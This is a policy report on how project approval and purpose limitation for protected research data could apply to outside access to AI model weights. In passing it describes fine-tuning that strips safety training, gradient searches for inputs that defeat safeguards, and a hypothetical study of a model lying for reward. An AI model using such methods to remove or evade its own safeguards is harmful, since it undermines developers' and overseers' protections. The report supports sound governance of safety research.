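# Approving research projects and limiting their purpose: from secure data access to AI model weights

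## What project approval and purpose limitation are, and what access to model weights allows

Project approval is a decision to let named people use a protected resource for a particular piece of research. Statistical offices make such decisions about tax and census records, health services about patient records, and genomic archives about DNA sequences. Approval lets researchers answer a stated question with stated data. A companion rule, purpose limitation, bars them from using the same data for anything else without a new decision.

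People who study artificial intelligence face a similar problem. Many companies that train AI models keep the inner workings of their most capable systems on their own servers, so outsiders who want to examine them have to ask for access.

### One application, from form to publication

Much research on sensitive public records takes place in a trusted research environment, a secure computing service where researchers analyse data without taking it away. Health bodies also call these safe havens or secure data environments. The UK government's policy paper *Secure data environment for NHS health and social care data* (2022) made them the default route to English NHS data for research, but *What are Secure Data Environments?*, from the charity-run site Understanding Patient Data, notes that "secure data environment" still has no standard definition for health data. The procedure for official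 statistics is more settled. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs an environment called the Secure Research Service, which had 868 active projects in July 2026.

Suppose an economist wants to study equality of opportunity with the Longitudinal Education Outcomes dataset, which links people's school and university records to their later earnings and benefits. Four parties are involved: the economist, the three government departments that hold the data, the panel that approves projects, and the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which provides the computing environment. The panel belongs to the UK Statistics Authority, which accredits researchers, projects and computing services under the Digital Economy Act 2017, so the economist needs accreditation for herself as well as approval for her project.

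She begins with an online form on her aims, her methods and the data she needs. According to ONS, its staff check that the application is complete and the project feasible, and the Centre for Applied Data Ethics assesses the ethics. The data holders then review the application. For this dataset, they are the Department for Education, HM Revenue and Customs and the Department for Work and Pensions, and each can reject it, according to the Department for Education's *Apply to access the Longitudinal Education Outcomes (LEO) dataset*. An application that passes these checks goes to the Research Accreditation Panel. Three panel members, at least one of them independent, consider each project by correspondence, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework*. They apply published criteria that Parliament approved in 2018. In the year to September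 2026, the median application took 50 working days from submission to approval, or 33 excluding time back with the researcher.

ONS then opens a project space and links the approved datasets to it. The economist works there from an approved location, and must use a designated safe room for the most sensitive datasets. Before she can take out a table or a draft paper, staff check that nothing in it could identify a person and that it fits the project's aims, as ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* explains. The project's purpose is therefore checked both before she gets access and before her results leave. Researchers may also use machine learning inside the service, but they may not export the resulting model files.

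ONS requires accredited researchers to make their outputs openly available. If the economist's question changes, she must submit a change request before pursuing the new one, and ONS reviews it in the same way as a new application.

### Safe projects and the law on purpose

Many such services organise their controls with a framework called the Five Safes, which ONS staff devised in 2003 for an earlier secure laboratory. *Five Safes*, by Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, frames it as five questions: whether the proposed study is a fitting use of the data (safe projects), whether the researchers will handle the data as they should (safe people), whether the data could reveal someone's identity (safe data), whether the facility limits unauthorised use (safe settings), and whether the results disclose anything confidential (safe outputs). Each answer is a matter of degree, and a data holder can offset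 a weak control with a strong one elsewhere. This report is about the safe-projects question, which project approval answers.

That question differs in kind from the other four. Ritchie and Tava, in *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?*, observe that "safe projects" requires judging whether the expected benefit to society outweighs the loss of privacy, while people, settings and outputs are procedures for carrying out that judgement. They concede that much of the benefit and loss can't be measured. Desai and colleagues list some awkward cases, such as a project whose results criticise the data owner. They also point out that heavier scrutiny lowers the data holder's own risk but may raise the risk that society loses a valid study, which approvers seldom consider.

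The legal principle of purpose limitation comes from Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and the UK keeps it in its own version of that law. An organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Under the EU text, further processing for scientific or statistical purposes does not count as incompatible if there are suitable safeguards. The principle by itself would therefore let many studies use a tax authority's records. The terms of our economist's approval are stricter and limit her to one project and one question. ONS tells data owners that they may know what their data are used for and may restrict or end that use.

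AI developers guard their models mainly against theft and misuse, and are less concerned with the privacy of people in a dataset. Data protection law would do little to limit a study of a model to its stated purpose, so that limit would have to come from a contract or a new statute.

### What weights are, and four levels of access

A language model is stored as a very large set of numbers called parameters, or weights. Training adjusts the weights, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. For each input, the model also computes intermediate values called activations, while the weights stay the same. Someone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards. In this report, weight access means any arrangement that lets an outsider inspect or modify weights or activations, whether or not the files leave the developer.

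Most of the vocabulary for describing access to models comes from two papers. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) examined 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what access each kind of study uses. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) tabulated the evaluation techniques each level of access allows. The categories in the two papers can be grouped into four levels.

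A researcher with only query access sends text to the model through an interface and reads its output. This is enough for many tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a version of the model without refusals can help plan a cyberattack. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought there was still plenty to learn this way. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends query access as the minimum for any informative audit, partly because it carries fewer risks than deeper access. However, while a query can reveal a failure, Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee there are none without further assumptions about the system.

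Fine-tuning is additional training on examples the researcher chooses. When it is done through an interface, the researcher uploads the examples and the developer's servers do the training, so she never handles the weights. She needs fine-tuning access to find out whether a harmful ability is gone or only dormant. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees, who studied how models behave after fine-tuning, said the project was basically impossible without it.

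Reading activations lets an auditor investigate what a model represents internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. Suppose an auditor worries that a model shifts its answers once a user mentions being conservative or liberal. If she can only query the model, she has to collect examples and look for a pattern. If she can also read activations, she can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the probe fails, she has better evidence that the model is not tailoring its answers to the user's politics, although the probe may simply be poor, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

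Full control of the parameters lets a researcher change a model as well as observe it. In an ablation, for example, she sets part of the network to zero and sees how the model's behaviour changes, a standard way to find out what that part does. Interpretability, the study of how models work inside, depends on experiments like this. Full control also allows attacks that use the model's gradients (calculations of how small changes would alter its output) to search for inputs that make it fail.

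Researchers can do all of this without taking a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any analysis on the developer's machines but cannot copy the parameters. In their table, every technique that works on the weights themselves also works under this arrangement. It closely resembles a trusted research environment and also needs output checks, because certain combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the parameters. Casper and colleagues call the design of such an interface an open research problem. Their alternative is a secure room at the developer's premises, where the auditor would work much like an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company.

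The usual colour labels for these levels are a poor basis for an approval form because their meanings vary between papers. Casper and colleagues count limited sight of activations as grey-box and the ability to fine-tune as white-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts custom fine-tuning under "outside-the-box" access, alongside training data and documentation. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box means access to logs and system prompts, with no view of the model's internals. Granting "grey-box access" therefore leaves it largely unclear what a researcher may do, and an approver would do better to list the permitted operations.

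The access given to outside evaluators has changed less than the terms used to describe it. In early 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading proprietary model that went beyond queries and limited documentation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that by January 2026 some evaluators had more time and could also read a model's written-out reasoning, but developers often still gave them only black-box access. Two evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions deeper pilots with government institutes and non-profits, but describes access to model internals as "currently highly limited". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate"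 access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to fill that gap, from queries with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information, though the link between these levels and the code's wording is their own interpretation.

### Why approval matters for weights that a developer holds

Some developers publish their models' weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download, and stresses that a developer cannot take back such a release. Project approval cannot restrict research on these models, because a researcher who wants to ablate one needs hardware and skill but not permission. When the weights stay on the developer's servers, a refusal ends the study or, at best, makes the researcher switch to a different model.

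Bucknall and Trager's figures show that diversion. Of the 18 papers by academic teams, ten used only open models, five worked through an interface, and one used internal access. Of the 37 industry papers, 26 used internal access. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied on an interface alone. The sample overstates industry's share of the field because the search began with the publications of five AI companies and laboratories, but that is unlikely to explain the difference in how the two groups work. Seven of the 12 interviewees, all academics, said that access often determined which projects went ahead.

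Open models cannot fully replace closed ones in research, because a finding about one model's internals does not establish what a different company's model has learned. Researchers with a safety question about a particular product need to study that product. In 2023 interviewees also complained that open models were too weak to show the behaviour they wanted to study. This is less of a problem now, because Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for open models that approach or match the frontier.

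Somebody has to choose among the requests. In the economist's case, the data holders could refuse her, but the final decision lay with a panel applying public criteria. A developer that lets outsiders study its weights is data holder, environment and panel at once, and the results may embarrass it. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), noted that OpenAI alone decided which uses of its GPT-3 model to permit, and suggested that a neutral third party might decide instead. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) urged policymakers to create an independently mediated access programme for researchers. Bucknall and Trager wanted developers to offer deeper access at least to "sufficiently trusted researchers, working on sufficiently relevant projects". That phrase leaves open who decides which studies merit access, and by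 what rule.

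## Deciding whether to vet the researcher, the project or both

Bucknall and Trager wanted deeper access for trusted researchers with relevant projects, which means testing both the researcher and the project. A scheme can apply both tests, as UK official statistics does. It can also vet only the researcher and let her choose her own questions, or ask her employer to vouch for her before anyone judges the study. The choice affects how much work the approver has and how much say it gets over what researchers investigate.

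### Accrediting people and projects separately

The Digital Economy Act has separate accreditations for the researcher, the project and the processor (the organisation that prepares the data or runs the secure environment). Each lasts up to five years, and all three must remain valid while the research continues. Our economist keeps her researcher accreditation when her education study ends, but her next study will need a new project accreditation.

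The UK Statistics Authority set out the conditions for researchers in its *Research Code of Practice and Accreditation Criteria*, published in March 2018, a few months before Parliament approved the criteria. The Authority has since drafted changes and consulted on them in *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026), with a closing date of 23 October 2026. It does not appear to have adopted them. In late November, its web page *Research Accreditation Panel* (2026) still gave the July 2018 criteria as the basis of the scheme. The Authority's board must give final approval to any new text, according to the *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 8 December 2025*.

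| Condition for researchers | March 2018 text | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification | A degree with a significant proportion of mathematics or statistics | A degree with relevant training in analysis or research methods, which may be mixed methods |
| Experience, in place of a degree | At least three years of quantitative research | At least two years of applied research |
| Training | Agree to any training the Authority requires | Complete training in safe data handling and disclosure control |
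| Public register | Agree to a public listing, barring exceptional reasons | The same |
| Declaration | Sign a promise to keep the conditions and protect confidentiality | The same, and reaffirm it if the Authority asks |

The proposals would let in more people from outside statistics. Both versions offer provisional accreditation to someone who is still gaining the necessary skills, if a fully accredited researcher supervises her and takes responsibility for her work. Anyone who wants to see the data to review a study before publication must meet the conditions for full accreditation.

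These conditions mostly establish competence. The Authority verifies the applicant's identity and asks her to disclose anything that counts for or against her, but neither version lists a criminal-record check or security clearance for researchers. Under the 2018 text, the processor's staff should have clearance at a level that suits the data they handle. That difference makes sense because staff may handle records before anyone has removed the names, whereas the researcher sees only de-identified data in an environment she can't copy from.

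The 2018 text gives eleven grounds for withdrawing a researcher's accreditation, including a dishonest application, a breach of the data access agreement, a relevant criminal conviction and negligently enabling an unaccredited person to reach identifiable data. The 2026 draft has ten, because it drops penalties from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, as a separate ground. It also extends the ground of not completing the training to cover failing it. Under both versions, the Authority may tell accredited environments when it suspends or removes a researcher's accreditation, which can stop someone who breaks the rules in one environment from moving to another.

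Both versions let the Authority remove a researcher who "has brought the accreditation scheme into disrepute". A statistics regulator has limited reason to abuse that power, since most studies are not about the regulator. The power would be dangerous in a scheme run by an AI developer, which might be tempted to use it against someone who had published an embarrassing finding about its model. A scheme for model weights would do better to list specific acts as grounds for removal, such as copying protected files or sharing a login.

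A project application must show that the study is lawful, ethical and in the public interest, that it needs the data it requests, and that the results will be public. It must also name every researcher who will use the data. The Authority can withdraw a project's accreditation if, for example, the study is no longer in the public interest or a court orders it to stop. Losing one researcher does not end the project, but the 2026 draft would also let the Authority withdraw accreditation when none of the project's researchers is still accredited.

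Vetting the project can reveal problems that the researcher's CV would not. A well-qualified economist may ask for far more data than her question needs, or propose a study that mainly benefits a private client. Neither kind of vetting prevents an approved researcher from doing something else once she has access, so monitoring is also needed.

Vetting both researchers and projects takes a lot of work. The UK Statistics Authority counts more than 6,400 accredited researchers and nearly 1,300 accredited projects. Dropping the project check would have eliminated about one in six of these accreditations, though probably the most laborious ones. The panel's terms of reference of June 2026 save less work but keep the project check. Staff at the secure environment validate each application against a standard tool that the panel has approved, and the Authority accredits projects that comply. Panel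 members review only the projects that need independent advice, in the way described for the economist's study, and receive periodic reports on the rest.

Under the Act, a public authority may prepare and host its own data for researchers, but it needs accreditation as a processor like anyone else. If the same rule applied to AI companies, a developer that let outsiders work on its weights in its own secure room would first have to satisfy an outside body that the room and its staff were suitable.

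Accrediting only the secure environment would not be enough. In December 2025 the panel discussed a plan to use the same framework to accredit the NHS's secure data environments, but not to approve researchers or projects. That could give health services a common security standard, but someone else would still have to decide which researchers to admit and for which studies. If a developer passed an equivalent inspection, an outside researcher would still not know how likely she was to be admitted.

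### Vetting the person and auditing the projects

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs the All of Us Research Program, which collects health records and DNA from volunteers. The programme approves researchers in advance but does not review each project before it starts, an arrangement known as a data passport. A researcher's institution first signs an agreement with the programme. Researchers then prove their identity, take training in responsible research and sign a code of conduct, after which they can start projects in the programme's online workbench. For individual genomes and other more sensitive data, they also need extra training and their institution's agreement to that tier of access.

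The programme uses audits instead of that review. She must describe the purpose of every project, and the programme publishes the description. The Resource Access Board can examine a project that raises concerns, and the programme can suspend a researcher who has broken the code.

An audit of this kind suits records that stay on the programme's own computers, because closing a researcher's account stops the misuse. It can't undo what she has already learned or published, and it relies on her describing her purpose honestly and in enough detail for someone to notice a problem. It also does little to prevent poor research, since a badly designed study can go ahead as long as it breaks no rules. That waste is tolerable if the workbench has enough capacity for everyone.

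Cabili, Carey and colleagues (2018) proposed something similar for genomic archives in *Simplifying research access to genomics and health data with Library Cards*. A geneticist who needs data from several archives has often had to apply to each one and prove every time that she is a genuine researcher. With a library card she would prove it once, and every archive with compatible rules would accept the card.

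The card would confirm who she is, but not whether a given study fits what the donors agreed to. If they gave their DNA for cancer research only, someone still has to check that the study fits that consent. A card can replace project review only for datasets whose terms allow any reasonable research by a qualified person.

Passports have the advantage that the approver decides before it knows what the researcher will investigate, which matters more for AI than for genomics. An owner that reviews projects can reject one that might lead to criticism of it, or delay the project until the researcher gives up. If she already holds a passport, the owner can stop her only if it finds a breach of the rules. It could still refuse passports to known critics, so the benefit depends on who issues them.

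### Having the institution vouch

The NIH's dbGaP, a repository of data on genes, traits and diseases, reviews each project after the applicant's institution has approved the request. A senior investigator describes her study and selects the datasets she wants. An authorised official at her university co-signs the request, which commits the university to the terms of use. An NIH data access committee then checks whether the study fits the limits on how each dataset may be used.

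The official's signature lets the NIH hold an organisation to the agreement. A university can discipline an employee and maintain secure computers for the data its researchers download. Secure computers matter less when the weights stay on a developer's servers, but the developer would still have good reason to want a university to sign the contract.

An institution's signature is weaker evidence about the researcher than it may seem, because an official at a large university can't know every applicant personally and the university usually wants its staff to get the data. Requiring a signature also shuts out people with no institution to sign for them. Safety research could lose a good deal of work as a result, since some capable interpretability researchers work independently or in very small organisations. The UK's rules for individuals are easier for them to meet, because a person can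 qualify on experience without holding a university post.

### What AI developers' programmes check

Several developers already have access programmes for outside researchers. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) compared the public terms of such programmes as of 19 September 2026. To be included, a programme had to offer frontier models or computing suitable for AI, name academic or non-profit researchers as eligible, publish its terms, and either be accepting applications or have announced another round. Ten of 15 programmes met these conditions. AI developers ran six, and the other four were a US public computing scheme and three programmes run by universities or a consortium.

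Two AI-assisted passes then coded the documents independently, using a fixed codebook. In both passes, nine of the ten programmes state at least one eligibility condition, six do not say how long access lasts, and seven report no measure of use or outcome. Five admit only certain types of institution.

The study is less reliable on matters that need interpretation. One pass counted 54 separate eligibility conditions and the other 37. Their agreement on that count was 0.23 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The totals for programmes that fail to assign liability also differed, at five and seven. The passes agreed perfectly on duration and institution type, so those findings are firmer, though they describe ten mostly American programmes on a single day.

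Most of these programmes make it cheaper for researchers to use a model. Six of the ten provide credits, two provide seats (user accounts), one allocates computing time and one offers a mixture. No programme on Lavinda's list provides weights. An applicant who fails to get credits can often pay to use the same model, but she can't buy access to private weights.

The programmes fall at different points between vetting the person and vetting the project. Anthropic's AI for Science programme gives credits to projects. Its Claude Team Plan for Scientists verifies a principal investigator, who can then add other researchers in her lab. Under the UK scheme, all of them would need to be named and accredited before accessing any data. The two coding passes produced different answers on whether Anthropic's terms make the investigator responsible for account use and the people she adds. This lack of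 clarity matters little for subsidised seats but would be a serious gap in an agreement about model weights.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is closer to a passport. It gives eligible life-science organisations specialised access for a fixed term. The standard term is a year, and high-risk access lasts about six months. UK researchers get five years whatever data they use. The shorter term for riskier access is worth copying because access is then reviewed more often where a mistake would do more damage.

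Lavinda had expected to find many hidden institutional requirements in the application process, but each of two passes found only three across all ten programmes. The difficulty tended to come after the award. In eight programmes on one pass and nine on the other, the public terms did not make clear how someone who won access could use it as intended without further action by the institution. These counts include doubtful cases, and the two passes agreed poorly on this item.

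The study also follows one award to a US university, where the researcher received a 25-seat workspace. University policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring AI products, even free ones. The researcher asked for permission to use the workspace with supervised students and non-confidential data, and received an automated ticket. Eighteen days later, the university had not made a decision, requested documents or named a person in charge. The researcher was Lavinda, so this is a participant's account of a single case. It can't show how often such delays occur, but it shows that an approval can be unusable until a second institution acts. A weights scheme that relies on a university's signature should settle who signs, and by when, before the access period starts.

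### Choosing for weights

Which check is useful depends on where a risk comes from. Project review is a poor defence against theft, because someone who intends to steal a model's weights can write an excellent proposal for an interpretability study. It also does little to stop a researcher from lending a login to a colleague or leaking confidential details about the model. These risks depend on the researcher and on how well the environment restricts her.

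How thoroughly to vet a researcher depends on the environment she works in. The UK can require only a degree, a course and a signature partly because researchers can't take the data away. A developer could require similarly little of someone who works through an interface that returns only checked results. Someone who could copy the model's parameters, even in principle, would need vetting closer to what the 2018 criteria require for processor staff.

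Other risks come from the project, however trustworthy the researcher is. Suppose she wants to fine-tune a model on dangerous biology to find out what a malicious user could get from it. The study may be valuable, but it would create a more dangerous model. Or she may use the model's gradients to search for inputs that defeat its safeguards, and end up with a list that also works on the public version. Somebody should review such plans in advance and decide whether a smaller experiment would answer the question, where the results can go and who will delete the altered model.

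Limited capacity is another reason to review projects. Experiments on a large model may occupy expensive hardware and the engineers who support it. If fifty people hold a researcher passport but there is room for only five studies, reviewers still have to compare the projects to choose which five should run.

A passport would be enough for work that uses a fixed list of operations, if the service has spare capacity and its environment prevents copying and blocks dangerous outputs. Queries, reading activations on ordinary inputs and training probes on those activations would usually qualify. Some ablations would too, if the altered model is deleted at the end of the session and the researcher can't use it to produce hazardous material. The researcher would register the purpose of each study, and an auditor could later compare it with the logs. The audit can come afterwards because mistakes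 in this kind of work can be contained, whereas closing the researcher's account would not contain a leak of the weights.

Passport holders should also need project approval to fine-tune a model towards dangerous abilities, search for attacks on a deployed product or export anything derived from the parameters. The passport would still save time, because reviewers would already know who the applicant was and could concentrate on the experiment. A researcher could hold a passport for years and apply for project approval only when a study went beyond the passport's list.

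As the UK does, such a scheme should name and accredit every member of a team and give supervised students provisional status. Someone other than the developer should have the power to issue and revoke passports. Otherwise, even if researchers could choose their own questions, the developer could select researchers whose questions it liked.

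## Writing a public-benefit test

Reviewers need a written standard, called a public-benefit test, for deciding whether a project serves the public. UK statistics law uses the terms "public interest" and "public good" instead, which the UK Statistics Authority treats as equivalent. A project passes the UK test only if its primary purpose is to serve the public interest in at least one of six ways.

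### Primary purpose and the six grounds

The word "primary" allows for other motives. Our economist may also want a promotion, and her university may want a well-cited paper. She would fail the test if she mainly wanted to help one company beat its competitors.

Three of the six grounds concern evidence for decisions. A project can provide evidence for public policy decisions, such as whether to change student grants. It can provide evidence for running a public service, for example by finding which pupils a tutoring programme fails to reach. Or it can inform other decisions likely to significantly benefit the economy, society or quality of life. A charity's or an employer's decision could count here, but the beneficiaries must be people in the UK, UK nationals, or people born in the UK who now live abroad.

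A project also qualifies if it significantly extends understanding of social or economic trends or events. The economist's study would meet this test even if no minister planned to act on it. A project qualifies too if it improves the quality, coverage or presentation of existing research, for example by adding a group of pupils whom earlier tables left out.

The remaining ground covers work to "replicate, validate, challenge or review" existing research, proposed publications and official statistics. ONS, the Authority's own executive office, produces many of those statistics, so the Authority has agreed in advance that trying to show its figures are wrong may serve the public. Its later ethics guidance also includes challenges to research on which the government has based a policy.

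This protection was weaker in the UK Statistics Authority's March 2018 draft of the code, which listed replication and challenge among its principles only where they led "to improvements" in existing research. The version that went to the UK's legislatures dropped that condition. An honest applicant could hardly have met it, because someone who reruns an analysis can't know beforehand whether she will find a mistake. If she finds none, the original study is no better, but people have more reason to rely on it.

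A test for model weights needs an equivalent ground. Developers publish claims about their models' safety, and outsiders can seldom check claims that depend on a model's internals. An applicant should be able to say she wants to check such a claim without having to predict that it will fail.

Such a ground binds only the people who apply the test. The Digital Economy Act permits public bodies to share data for research but does not require them to, so a department can refuse a critical project that the panel would have accepted. A developer could also refuse such projects unless it had given up that right when it joined the scheme.

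### What the 2026 draft would change

The UK Statistics Authority proposes to keep all six grounds word for word but change the conditions around them. The 2018 criteria require applicants to request no more data than the project needs, while the 2026 draft would require them to show that the data are "necessary and proportionate".

The ethics condition would change more. In 2018 the Authority listed examples of evidence it might ask for, including evidence that the applicant had considered the public's views. The draft drops these examples and requires a strategy for reducing any harm the applicant expects. Applicants would have to consider harm in every case, but the criteria for projects would no longer mention the public's views. The draft does require processors to assess whether their own work with the data is consistent with public expectations.

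The main change concerns publication. The 2018 criteria require researchers to make all their results openly and permanently available once a project is complete. This caused difficulties as more government analysts applied. According to the UK Statistics Authority's minutes for September 2022, the panel decided that an internal report alone could not satisfy the rule. Even so, the Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minutes 06 December 2022* (2022) record that requests for exemptions were increasing, especially from government departments. The panel agreed to consider an exemption only where the risks of publishing outweighed the public benefits. It had trouble defining such cases, but it mentioned unsuccessful preliminary work and projects whose results could cause public harm.

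The 2026 draft would add an exception to the criteria. In exceptional circumstances, the Authority could let researchers publish later than usual, or omit details that "would jeopardise the research's contributions to the public interest". The Authority would then have to put the justification on a public register, so readers would at least know that something was missing and why.

The wording is still loose enough for a department to argue that an embarrassing figure should be left out because it would undermine confidence in the policy the research was meant to improve. The public register makes that argument harder to make but doesn't prevent it. A developer would be tempted to argue the same about a finding on its own model, so the criteria for a weights scheme should explicitly rule out embarrassment as a reason to withhold a result.

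### Three other ways to define benefit

The US Census Bureau defines benefit much more narrowly. Under Title 13, the law that governs its data collection, a project that uses its confidential records must benefit the Bureau's own programmes. The Bureau's *Census Bureau Benefits Statements* lists 13 ways to do so. A researcher might improve how the Bureau estimates missing answers, link records from different years, or identify shortcomings in its surveys. If the project uses federal tax information, benefiting the Bureau must be its predominant purpose, and only nine of the 13 ways count.

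If our economist proposed a similar study to the U.S. Census Bureau, she would have to offer something the Bureau could use, such as a better way to follow people across datasets, as well as showing the study's value to education policy. In older review standards, archived in 2008, the Bureau also considered scientific merit, feasibility, confidentiality and whether the applicant clearly needed non-public data, but gave the most weight to its own benefit. This requirement is specific to the Bureau's law. Researchers don't need a benefit statement to use data from other federal statistical agencies, according to *Benefits to the U.S. Census Bureau*, a guide from Michigan RDC, one of the secure centres that host this work.

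An AI developer might like the Bureau's approach because it would let the developer approve studies that help its engineers and reject those that mainly help regulators or the public. The Bureau's criteria do cover finding faults, but in programmes that the Bureau wants to improve. Its follow-up is more worth copying, because projects in the secure centres must file annual reports and, at the end, a certificate documenting how they delivered the promised benefits.

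The European Health Data Space Regulation, an EU law on sharing health records, lists both permitted and prohibited purposes. Public authorities called health data access bodies decide on applications. *D5.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations* (Andacheh, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026) explains how the two lists work together, but it is not legally binding.

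The law permits six purposes: public or occupational health, policymaking and regulation, official statistics, education in health or care, scientific research, and better care. Only public bodies and EU institutions, or others acting under their mandate, may rely on the first three. Research can include innovation and AI development if it is scientifically rigorous and relevant to public health. The law prohibits use for advertising, harmful or addictive products, decisions that harm or discriminate against people, and activities that conflict with national ethical rules.

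An application fails if its purpose is not on the permitted list, even if the law does not expressly prohibit that purpose. If the purpose is on the list, the access body must still check for signs of prohibited use. For example, a company could describe developing an addictive product as research, and the second check gives the reviewer a reason to refuse. The UK criteria have no list of prohibited uses and address harm through the ethics condition.

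Andacheh and colleagues also cover data that contain trade secrets, which resemble a developer's weights. They advise access bodies to protect the secrets with contracts, derived datasets or secure environments. An access body may refuse access if it can't ensure adequate protection. A weights scheme could also consider safeguards before refusal, so a developer who cites commercial secrecy would first have to explain why a secure environment would not solve the problem.

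In guidance published in December 2022, the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health and care data in England, defined public benefit as a net good. The benefit may be indirect or take years to appear, but someone must be able to identify it, and the associated risks must not outweigh it. Reviewers must therefore consider benefit and harm together, whereas the UK statistics criteria let an applicant establish the benefit under one heading and deal with the harm under another. The Guardian's approach is the better starting point for model weights, because the most useful study may also be the most dangerous.

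### What members of the public made of "public good"

In 2022 ADR UK, which helps researchers use government records, and the Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics watchdog, asked members of the public what the term meant to them. Sixty-eight people took part in workshops held in London, Cardiff, Glasgow, Belfast and online. People who worked with data or studied it could not take part. Participants discussed hypothetical uses of data for most of a day and received a £150 voucher, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation. Ten of them were invited back a month later to check the researchers' analysis and discuss how to apply it.

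*Public perceptions of public good* (Harkness, Rijneveld and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants gave the usual terms different meanings. They tended to understand "public good" as something wholly good. They often took "public interest" to mean something the public finds interesting, and "public benefit" to mean a tangible gain that might not be good for everyone. An application form should therefore spell out its criteria, because applicants and the public may understand these terms differently.

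They also disagreed about who counts as the public. Some wanted research to help as many people as possible, while others wanted to put the greatest need first, however few people had it. The follow-up group agreed that reviewers could judge a project by need rather than by how many people it would help. It also accepted research that only improves understanding, or that validates or challenges established evidence. This supports two of the less practical UK grounds.

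Participants worried a good deal about harm, and stereotyping and discrimination appeared to concern them more than data breaches. They wanted someone to assess the risk of such harms before researchers got access, and wondered whether this assessment could be part of the public-good test. Many also considered it harmful to leave useful data unused because access was too slow or too restricted. Reviewers who followed both views would have to weigh the harm a study might do against the harm of refusing it.

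Participants wanted diverse public panels to help make these decisions case by case, partly because they did not trust politicians to define the public good. When the accreditation panel heard the findings that December, it asked its staff to propose ways of including public opinion in the process.

The dialogue is better evidence of what concerns people than of how common each concern is. The sample was small and not representative, and both sponsors had an interest in public support for data research. Their staff stayed throughout the London workshop, but left the later ones after presenting so that participants would feel freer to criticise them. The participants were also discussing records about people like themselves, and might feel differently about access to a company's model.

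### Whether the test is too loose

Even the people responsible for the UK test find it hard to apply. The UK Statistics Authority's data ethics centre acknowledges in *Considering Public Good in Research and Statistics* (2021) that researchers "often struggle with articulating public good". Humpherson wrote in *Enabling the case for research and statistics*, the Authority's blog post about that guidance, that serving the public good "is easy to say" and that there was surprisingly little work on the idea. A vague test favours experienced applicants because they learn which phrases work, while newcomers have to guess.

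The Authority says in its defence that it decides each project on its content. A precise rule would exclude valuable questions that nobody foresaw when writing it. That is a fair reason to keep the grounds broad, but applicants still need to know how reviewers interpret them. Publishing decisions with reasons would show applicants this without narrowing the criteria.

A related complaint is that almost any serious study can pass, since it is hard to think of competent social research that neither extends understanding nor improves on earlier work. The total of nearly 1,300 accredited projects means little without the number of refusals. Even a low refusal rate wouldn't prove that the test is useless, because the test may deter applications for marketing or private investigations, or lead people to redesign their projects before applying. The test sets only a minimum standard, so a weights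 scheme with little computing capacity would need a separate way to rank the projects that pass.

Some critics object that any claim of benefit is a guess, since nobody knows what a study will find. The UK Statistics Authority's checklist partly addresses this because it covers how likely the benefits are as well as what they might be. The Census Bureau's certificates go further, because reviewers can use them to compare the promised benefits with what happened. But if future access depended on keeping such promises, researchers would have good reason to promise small, safe results. It would be better to use the certificates to improve reviewers' predictions than to punish researchers whose studies failed. The benefit of a replication is easier to predict, because a competent check is useful whatever the result.

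Another objection is that the test favours policy-relevant work over basic research. Half the grounds concern evidence for decisions, and an applicant has an easier case to make if a government department is waiting for her results. The ground for extending understanding is a reasonable answer to this objection in economics or sociology. The UK Statistics Authority interprets it to include helping the public understand issues and make informed choices. But it covers only social and economic trends or events, so it would do little to help someone who wants to study how a neural network works.

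### Three illustrative applications for weight access

The three invented applications below show how the UK grounds would work if an approver used them for model weights. All concern the same model, whose developer keeps the weights private.

A university team wants to study deception in an AI model. The team would give the model situations where a false answer earns a reward, and look for activations that distinguish deliberate falsehoods from mistakes. It would then ablate parts of the network to see whether they cause the deception.

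A second team wants to know how well the model's safeguards survive fine-tuning. It would train copies of the model on different kinds of examples and measure how often each copy still refuses harmful requests.

The third applicant is a commercial evaluation firm. A bank is paying it to find out whether the model would reveal customers' confidential information, and the firm has asked for full access to the weights.

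| UK ground | Deception study | Fine-tuning study | Paid evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for public policy | Yes, if regulators might rely on such detection methods | Yes, on whether developers should offer fine-tuning | Only if regulators can see the results |
| Evidence for public services | Only if a public service uses the model | Only if a public service uses the model | No, the client is a bank |
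| Evidence for other beneficial decisions | Plausible | Yes, for businesses that fine-tune the model | Yes, for the bank and its customers |
| Replicating or challenging existing research | Yes, if it tests a published claim | Yes, if it tests a published claim | Yes, if it tests a published claim |
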